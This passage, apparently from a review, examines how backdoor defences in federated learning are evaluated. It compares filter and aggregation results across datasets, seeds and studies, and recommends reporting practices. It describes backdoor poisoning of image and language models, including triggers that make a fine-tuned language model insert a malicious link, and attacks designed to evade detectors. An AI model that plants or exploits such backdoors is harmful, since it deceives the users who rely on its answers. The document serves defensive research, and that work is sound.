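| Classes with less than one image | about 1 of 10 | about 34 of 100 |
| Share of the client's most common class | about 40% | about 8% |
| Standard deviation of client size (mean 500) | 220 images | 70 images |

A CIFAR-10 client has images of nearly every class, but one class dominates. A CIFAR-100 client has no images of a third of the classes and only a handful of most others. Client sizes also vary three times as much on CIFAR-10 because, with only ten classes, a few large or small shares affect the total more.

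Giving each client the same number of classes doesn't make the splits of two datasets equally uneven. If each client has two classes at random, two clients share at least one class 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 4% of the time on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues found that filters did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and attributed this to the larger number of labels making the task harder. But the clients also had fewer classes in common, so the more uneven split could also explain the result.

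FEMNIST has no α, because α controls how images are randomly assigned to clients, and FEMNIST's images are already grouped by writer. One could find the α that best reproduces the writers' mix of labels, but it wouldn't capture differences in handwriting. When Chen and colleagues switch their other datasets to an IID split, they leave FEMNIST as it is. The division by writer also varies between papers. Dao and colleagues treat each writer as a client, while Ye and colleagues give each client several writers, which should make clients more alike.

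### What carried over from CIFAR-10 to FEMNIST

The next table shows the mean ASR over the last 30 attack rounds when Dao and colleagues tested aggregation rules with random client selection.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 (%) | Fixed trigger, FEMNIST (%) | Rare inputs, CIFAR-10 (%) | Rare inputs, FEMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 65.2 | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| Median | 59.5 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 88.5 |
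| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 57.3 | 93.0 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 99.4 | 54.0 | 96.5 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 98.3 | 14.5 | 95.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 0.2 | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 66.9 | 46.8 | 93.8 |

Absolute scores clearly don't transfer between datasets, but the direction of a defence's effect sometimes does. RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For the fixed trigger, its ASR was higher than FedAvg's by 22.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 34.2 on FEMNIST, and it was also higher on both datasets for rare inputs. When the attackers instead magnified their updates and attacked in a single round, RFA cut the fixed trigger's ASR from 99.4% to 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on FEMNIST. So in this benchmark, RFA helped against a single large attack but made a long series of small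 ones more successful, on both datasets.

This repetition makes it unlikely that the result is specific to CIFAR-10. It doesn't prove that the geometric median caused it, because the experiments on both datasets used the same code. A difference in server learning rates, one possible reason for RFA's high ASR on CIFAR-10, would have the same effect on FEMNIST. The trimmed mean and FoolsGold also had a higher ASR than FedAvg against the fixed trigger on both datasets, which fits that explanation.

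Other rankings reversed between datasets. Against rare-input attacks, Krum and FoolsGold did better than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on FEMNIST. The size of a difference is also hard to compare across datasets, because attack success under FedAvg was already 91.6% on FEMNIST and could be at most 8.4 points higher under a worse rule.

Rankings of filters changed even more. These are the detection results for the fixed trigger, in rounds with at least one poisoned client:

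| Filter | CIFAR-10 precision (%) | CIFAR-10 recall (%) | FEMNIST precision (%) | FEMNIST recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 29.5 | 42.7 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 18.1 | 23.5 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 69.4 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 58.1 | 93.7 |

DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models and groups them by the results, had the lowest recall on CIFAR-10 and the highest on FEMNIST. FLAME rose from second-last to second. Multi-Krum fell from first to fourth, although it was given the number of poisoned updates in both cases. An operator who used the CIFAR-10 results to choose a filter for handwriting would have picked Multi-Krum, even though three other filters had higher recall on FEMNIST.

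The number of clients is a more likely cause of FLDetector's poor result on FEMNIST than the handwriting. FLDetector uses clients' past updates to detect attackers, but the average client took part less than once in the test's 100 rounds. Its precision was 10.6%, which is what flagging clients at random would give.

Dao and colleagues suggest that optimised triggers are weaker on FEMNIST because its small grey images leave less room to optimise. Without a defence, A3FL's ASR fell from 96.9% on CIFAR-10 to 60.1% on FEMNIST, but IBA's fell only from 100% to 97.6%. The images may explain A3FL's drop, but the change of network and the larger number of clients fit the result just as well.

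### A closer match: CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10

Ye and colleagues changed fewer things at once when they compared CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10. The two datasets have the same ten labels, and the tests used the same network, number of clients and attack. Several of the nine filters worked under moderate skew on CIFAR-10, but they failed in almost every case on CINIC-10.

Uneven data can't fully explain this, because the problem was already present with IID data. When the researchers plotted clients using measurements from five of the filters, honest and poisoned clients were much harder to tell apart on IID CINIC-10 than on IID CIFAR-10. They attributed this to CINIC-10's more varied images, which make honest clients' training pull the model in less consistent directions.

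However, CINIC-10 is also 4.5 times larger than CIFAR-10. If each client's data grew by the same factor, clients would take about 4.5 times as many training steps per round, so their models would have more time to drift apart. Cutting CINIC-10 down to CIFAR-10's size would show how much of the failure remains when only the variety differs. The contrast is strong evidence that success on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee success on similar pictures, but without that test it is weaker evidence that variety is the reason.

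### FLAME in three studies

Results can disagree just as badly when the dataset stays the same. Three studies tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, α = 0.5, 100 clients and a split trigger:

| | Ye and colleagues | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Success: ASR below 20% | ASR 49.6% | ASR 8.8% |
| Scoring | Accuracy loss also at most 3% | Mean of last 30 attack rounds | Last attack round, mean of five seeds |
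| Poisoned clients | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Clients per round | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Poisoned updates per round | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Poisoned data rate | 20% | 31% | 8% |

FLAME succeeded against 30 poisoned clients and against 4 but failed against 10, so the number of poisoned clients can't explain the pattern by itself unless FLAME fails only at intermediate numbers. The second and third studies had the same number of clients per round, so that number can't explain the difference between their results. The failure coincided with the highest poisoned data rate, but when Ye and colleagues raised that rate within their experiment, FLAME did better.

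Even the direction of FLAME's effect differs. Lian and colleagues measured an ASR of 86.4% without a defence, and FLAME lowered it by 77.6 points. In Dao and colleagues' runs, the undefended ASR was only 37.8%, and FLAME raised it by 11.8 points.

A filter can help the attacker by removing a larger share of honest updates than of poisoned ones, as FLAME seems to have done in Dao and colleagues' test. It flagged 35.6% of poisoned updates, but only 11.7% of its flags were correct. Rounds with an attacker had about 1.5 poisoned updates out of ten, so FLAME must have flagged around 4.5 updates per round, including nearly half of the honest ones. Poisoned updates made up about 15% of the updates submitted in these rounds and about 18% of those FLAME kept. In Lian and colleagues' runs, by contrast, FLAME blocked 83% of poisoned updates.

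Local training is a plausible reason for the difference. Lian and colleagues trained poisoned clients for longer than honest ones, which should make poisoned updates stand out. But the studies also started from different models, and only Dao and colleagues used one already trained with FLAME switched on. The implementations could matter too. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size, and that a poor choice could make it reject honest updates.

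Three results are too few to distinguish between this many explanations. Six differences with two possible values each give 64 combinations, so testing them all with five seeds each would take 320 runs. That is a lot of computing, but Lian and colleagues did 875 runs for their study of split triggers.

### Text and tables

Moving from images to text usually changes the model, the attack and the measures too. Dao and colleagues attacked two text systems with no defence in place. One used the language model ALBERT to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the other predicted the next word in Reddit comments. ASR stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, while the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 averaged 58.2%.

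The text and CIFAR-10 experiments used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show that text is easier to attack. Poisoned clients in the text experiments put the trigger in all of their data and magnified their updates, while those in the CIFAR-10 experiment put it in less than a third of their data and did not magnify their updates. When attackers did magnify their updates on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 99.4%.

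The scores aren't comparable across datasets either. With two classes, every negative tweet that the model gets wrong counts as a success for an attacker who wants "positive". ALBERT's accuracy was 72.7%, so if it erred equally often on both classes, ASR would be about 27% without any backdoor. Even a defence that removed the backdoor completely would then miss a 20% limit. For next-word prediction, the benchmark measures ordinary performance by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that follow. Perplexity can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

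The rankings changed again on tabular data. In Ye and colleagues' tests on loan applications, only two filters worked, and both had failed on images under label skew. Chen and colleagues tested attacks without defences on images, text and tables, and argue that conclusions from one kind of data may not hold for another. Their results support this warning but can't show that the kind of data caused the differences, because they used convolutional networks for images, transformers for text and simple multilayer networks for tables.

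### Language models with poison in every client's data

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different threat. Several honest organisations jointly fine-tune a language model to answer questions, but each has unknowingly collected poisoned examples from its users. When a question contains the trigger, the model adds a sentence with a malicious link to its answer.

Each of four question-answering datasets was divided among 25 clients, and 10% of every client's examples were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger is a biblical writing style.

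| Defence | WebQA (%) | FreebaseQA (%) | CoQA (%) | NQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Krum | 94.3 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 18.9 |
| Median | 93.3 | 99.3 | 22.1 | 9.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.0 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 8.3 |
| FreqFed | 93.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 20.3 |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The failures on the first two datasets shouldn't count as evidence that Krum or FreqFed works worse on language models than on images. Both rules are designed to find a minority of bad clients, but here every client was equally poisoned. ProtegoFed instead has each client remove suspicious examples before training, using each example's gradient and a reference point that the server builds from all clients.

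The NQ column is harder to explain. The paper concludes that existing defences are ineffective when every client has some poisoned data, yet four of them cut ASR on NQ from 99.3% to about 20% or less. The same four defences barely changed ASR on FreebaseQA, which had the same number of training examples, clients and poisoned examples. The median and the trimmed mean are closely related rules, but their results on CoQA were 77 points apart. Some of this variation could be chance, since there is only one figure per setting and no measure of spread. Even so, NQ and WebQA taken separately would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the defences work.

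ProtegoFed's result is much more consistent. ASR was 0.0% for all four kinds of trigger on all four datasets, and zero is a realistic floor because an unpoisoned model would not be expected to produce the attacker's link. Zhao and colleagues also report near-perfect detection on "non-IID" data with α = 0.5, but in their experiments α controls how unevenly the poisoned examples are spread over clients. The result therefore doesn't show how well ProtegoFed would handle the uneven labels that defeat filters on CIFAR-10.

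### Averages, counterexamples and controlled changes

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several clients and decided not to average their attack success rates (ASRs). One study forces attackers into every round, another measures ASR after the attack ends, and a third averages ASR over clients, so the scores don't measure the same thing.

Averages can mislead even within one benchmark. Krum's mean ASR against rare inputs over CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST is 64.5%, compared with 69.1% for FedAvg. Krum helped on one dataset and did slight harm on the other, so the lower mean does not show a small benefit on both. Adding a third dataset could change the conclusion.

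A single dataset can still disprove a general claim. FLShield's failure on IID CINIC-10 refutes the claim that filters work whenever clients have similar data, and the NQ results refute the claim that no aggregation rule helps when every client has some poisoned data. Neither counterexample shows how common such cases are.

Estimating the effect of non-IID data requires a more controlled comparison. CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 and FEMNIST split by writer are both non-IID, but comparing them cannot isolate the effect of uneven data. Chen and colleagues compare ideal and practical conditions on the same datasets, but their practical setting combines uneven labels with slower devices and unreliable connections, so the comparison measures their combined effect. The cleanest design keeps the images, network, clients and attack the same and changes only how the data is split, as Ye and colleagues do within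 each dataset. Even then, the estimate applies only to that dataset and that way of splitting it.

Researchers can also alter one property of the data. Lian and colleagues found that four attackers did better with a split trigger than with a whole one when the pieces were in the corners of the image. To test whether this depended on colour, they converted CIFAR-10 to greyscale and trained the same network. After 100 benign rounds, the split trigger led by 18.5 points on grey images and 16.6 on colour ones, so colour wasn't the reason. On photographs of traffic signs, resized to match CIFAR-10's images, the split trigger was also ahead in all five seeds, but only by 2.6 points.

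## How far can a published difference between two defences be trusted?

A lead of 2.6 points, like the split trigger's on traffic signs, can be solid evidence or meaningless, depending on how much the figure would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. Training a new model usually changes the figure much more than testing the same model on new images.

### Test images and training runs

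On CIFAR-10, ASR is a share of the 9,000 test images outside the target class. If a model's true ASR is *p* and the test uses *n* images, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) at an ASR of 10% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{9000}}\approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3 points. Another 9,000 images would rarely move the result by a full point.

A new training run can change which clients the attacker controls and when the server selects them. When Lian and colleagues trained a simple network on Fashion-MNIST with one attacker, ASR had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. With a standard deviation of *s* = 30 points and *r* = 5 runs, the standard error of the mean is

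$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{r}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 13.4\text{ points}$$

This error is more than forty times the sampling error, and using more test images would not reduce it. Reducing it to 3 points would take 100 runs. If two defences both vary this much, the standard error of the gap between them after five runs each is 19 points, so a 10-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. With four attackers on undefended CIFAR-10 models, the standard deviation was only 4.7 points. If two methods varied that little, a 10-point gap would be convincing after five runs each.

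A paper can report ASR to a tenth of a point even if each defence was trained only once. The decimal is nearly accurate for that one model, but it doesn't show what ASR another training run would produce.

### Backdoors that either take hold or fail

A mean is a poor summary when no run comes near it. The split trigger has a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 36.0% on the small MNIST network, where the backdoor seems to have worked in two of five runs. An operator who trains one such model will get an ASR that is either very high or close to zero.

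Suppose a defence is then tried in five more runs and the backdoor fails in all of them, so mean ASR drops from 36% to 0%. This drop could be due to chance. If the defence did nothing and the backdoor was going to succeed in two of the ten runs, both successes would fall in the same group of five 44% of the time.

Counting successful runs shows how weak this evidence is. Two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Lian and colleagues report such counts, treating an ASR of at least 80% as a success. The backdoor failed in 17 of 60 models with a split trigger and in 3 of 60 with the whole trigger.

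### Pairing runs by seed

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If two defences use the same seed, they can face the same attackers, data split and sequence of client draws, and much of the luck cancels out. These are invented ASRs for two defences:

| Seed | Defence A (%) | Defence B (%) | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 35 | 41 | 6 |
| 3 | 58 | 69 | 11 |
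| 4 | 71 | 76 | 5 |
| 5 | 84 | 94 | 10 |
| Mean | 52 | 60 | 8 |

Defences A and B differ by 8 points. The standard error of that difference is 18 points if their results are treated as two unrelated groups, but 1.1 if the results are subtracted within each seed, because a seed that is bad for A is also bad for B.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences and asks only which defence was ahead. If the two were equally good, each seed would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all five favour the same defence is

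$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5=0.0625$$

A two-sided sign test compares two defences by counting how often each does better across paired seeds, ignoring the size of the differences. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.031 with six, so five seeds cannot reach the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, however large the gap. A test that uses the sizes could reach it with five, but the common choice, the paired *t*-test, assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. They don't when the backdoor takes hold in some runs and fails in others.

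Lian and colleagues apply 0.0625 only to one comparison chosen in advance. Eight aggregation rules make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, one rule would still beat the other on all five seeds in one or two of those pairs. Related results also don't count as separate evidence. The 24 results in their main experiment include each set of models twice, once when the attack ended and once 100 rounds later.

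### Fifty defence papers and three re-tests

More seeds help only against chance. If the set-up favours a defence, every seed will agree on the wrong answer. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences against poisoning. An extended version from 2025, *Decoding FL Defenses* by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, describes six pitfalls:

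| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little damage | About 30% of papers relied on MNIST |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% used IID data |
| Slow training methods | About 40% used FedSGD, where a client sends one training step per round |
| Small systems only | Only 24% tested the setting with very many devices |
| Simple attacks | About 40% used only basic ones, such as flipped labels or random noise |
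| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% measured results for individual clients |

The two versions describe the MNIST figure differently. In the 2025 abstract, around 30% of papers used only MNIST. In the 2023 version, the 30% were papers that based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, and some of the examples also used other datasets.

Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defences, usually with 20% of clients malicious. They used untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs, so they reported accuracy and no attack success rate (ASR).

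Khan and colleagues found that an attack on the trimmed mean cut accuracy only from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, but from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. The loss also depended on how the data was divided among clients. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 9 points at the most uneven setting of a common method that sorts clients into groups with similar data, and 27 points with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1.

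FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm, even after Khan and colleagues added noise to the images or labels, but it found none on FEMNIST. The researchers also designed an attack tailored to FLDetector, which kept malicious updates about as close to the detector's predictions as honest ones. Under this attack, with FedAvg and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed all the malicious clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10. The failure on FEMNIST is not evidence that the attack works, because FLDetector had already failed there without it.

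The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that clients would have sent without the attack, which saves the clients most of the retraining. It worked well on simple datasets. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues gave it real client updates for a fifth of the rounds, and it reached about 76% accuracy. Retraining from scratch with honest clients for the same number of real rounds did better, reaching about 80%.

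These re-tests are strong evidence that a defence's reputation can rest on an easy test, but their percentages don't transfer directly to backdoor research because the 2023 review concentrated on untargeted attacks. The two threats differ greatly in large systems. With text from the programming forum Stack Overflow and roughly 300,000 clients, an untargeted attack did no damage to plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor succeeded half the time when the attacker controlled 0.01% of 80,000 participants.

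### Errors in code and unequal tuning

Besides the triggers added after normalisation, Dao and colleagues found faults in the official code of several published attacks. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade filters, miscalculates the distances between clusters when it runs the DeepSight defence, which seriously weakens DeepSight's detection. The results therefore make DeepSight look worse than it is, and anyone who reused the code to compare DeepSight with a new defence would overrate the new defence. The code for Neurotoxin, an attack meant to last longer, uses the same data to train and test the backdoor, so its score may partly reflect memorised examples. Dao and colleagues conclude in their ICLR 2026 abstract that such bugs inflated the attacks' reported performance.

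The batch-normalisation fault in Lian and colleagues' own code was easy to notice with FLAME because it crashed every CIFAR-10 run. The Multi-Krum and FLTrust figures were more likely to mislead, because a wrong attack success rate can look plausible. The fault had distorted both defences' scores and the comparison between them. The researchers repeated all the CIFAR-10 defence runs.

Unequal tuning can create a gap even when the code is correct. On the small networks, the split trigger trailed the whole trigger by up to 56 points because Lian and colleagues had tuned the number of training passes on poisoned clients for the whole trigger. When they let each version use its best setting of two, four or six passes, the split trigger led by 1.7 points on MNIST and 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

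The same thing can happen when researchers tune their own defence and run the others at published settings. Using the same value for every defence doesn't fully solve this. Dao and colleagues used a server learning rate of 0.1 wherever a defence had one, but that value may suit some defences better than others. Giving each defence the same number of tuning trials is fairer. The reported results should also exclude the tuning runs. Lian and colleagues used one seed only for calibration and fixed the settings of their main experiment before running the five seeds they reported.

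### Attacks tried and attacks ruled out

A test gives the success of the attacks in it, and a better attack may exist. If 𝒜 is the set of all attacks within the attacker's means and 𝒯 is the set that the researchers tried, then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\text{ASR}(a)\;\geq\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{T}}\text{ASR}(a)$$

The measured worst case is a lower limit on the true worst case. Stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned earlier claims that a defence was robust.

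The choice of attacks also affects which defence wins. These are Dao and colleagues' ASRs for three filters on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | BackdoorIndicator (%) | FLDetector (%) | Multi-Krum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 81.6 | 51.9 | 12.2 |
| Split trigger | 2.1 | 30.4 | 3.4 |
| Rare inputs | 24.4 | 41.9 | 35.4 |
| A3FL | 17.2 | 93.5 | 60.5 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

FLDetector would come out 30 points ahead of BackdoorIndicator in a paper that tested only the fixed trigger, but 28 points behind in one that tested only the split trigger. A more sophisticated attack can also be easier to stop, since BackdoorIndicator did far better against A3FL's optimised trigger than against a fixed patch.

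A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that covers every attack within stated limits. One kind, which Khan and colleagues call Ensemble FL, trains models on different groups of clients and lets them vote. In a simplified version, the server divides 100 clients into 20 separate groups of five and trains one model per group. Suppose 15 models label a picture "stop sign" and five label it "speed limit". A poisoned client belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If no more than four clients are poisoned, then without them "stop sign" would still have won by at least 11 votes to 9. With *v*<sub>1</sub> votes for the winner and *v*<sub>2</sub> for the runner-up, the guarantee holds for *K* poisoned clients as long as

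$$K<\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

The server can check this for each picture as it arrives, without knowing the trigger. The proof doesn't depend on what the poisoned clients send.

Even a unanimous vote of 20 models protects against at most nine poisoned clients, and an attacker who can register extra clients may exceed that number. The groups must also train separately, and an attacker must not be able to place one client in several groups. Each model learns from only five clients, which is likely to lower accuracy.

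The guarantee means that poisoning can't have changed the winning label, but the label may still be wrong. If an optimised trigger works on a model that no one has poisoned, as IBA's did up to 60% of the time, it may also work on the unpoisoned models that vote. CRFL, another certified defence, limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise, and its proof has its own conditions. Two certificates are comparable only if they cover attackers with the same powers.

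### The case for common benchmarks, and its limits

A common benchmark removes many of these problems. Dao and colleagues ran every filter in the table above against the same attacks, with the same network and data split, so differences in set-up can't explain the gaps between their results. Several popular methods did worse under such shared conditions than their original papers had reported. Dang and colleagues want the field to go further, with standard non-IID splits, public collections of attacks, and reports on delay, energy use and differences between clients as well as accuracy.

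However, comparisons on a fixed benchmark all depend on its designers' assumptions. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, so their main comparisons leave out FLTrust, which needs such data. Those comparisons therefore can't help an operator who has clean data decide whether to use FLTrust.

An explanation drawn from one benchmark can also fail on another. Dao and colleagues found the split trigger 20 points weaker than a fixed one on undefended CIFAR-10 models, and attributed the gap to random client selection. Lian and colleagues also selected clients at random, but their split trigger ended up within a point of the whole one.

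A standard attack can be too easy to defend against in one form. Most tests of split triggers place the pieces close together, as the original DBA did. After Lian and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse, the ASR of the whole trigger in this compact layout was 20.9%. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the ASR after the same repair was 35.4% for the whole trigger and 58.4% for the split one. A benchmark that included only the compact layout would have made Neural Cleanse look much more effective than it is.

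A benchmark is a good way to compare defences, but operators should repeat the comparison with their expected number of clients, kind of data and server resources before choosing a defence.

### What a paper should report

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The result for every seed, with the same seeds for each defence | Mistaking luck for a difference, or trusting an average that no run came near |
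| The main comparison, chosen in advance, with at least six seeds | Picking the one unanimous result out of many |
| The attacker's budget, and how many malicious updates the defence admitted | Crediting a defence for facing a weaker attack |
| Accuracy and ASR from the same stated rounds, during and after the attack | Combining the best figures of different models |
| Runs without a defence and without an attack on the same data split | Crediting a defence for an easy dataset |
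| The tuning trials allowed for each defence | Beating a rival that was badly set up |
| The code, with checks on where the trigger enters and whether test data is separate | Publishing a bug as a finding |
| Results for each client and class | Hiding a group that the defence fails |
| The worst result over all attacks tried, including one designed against the defence | Treating a weak test as proof of safety |
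| For a certificate, the largest number of poisoned clients and every other assumption | Relying on a guarantee outside its limits |
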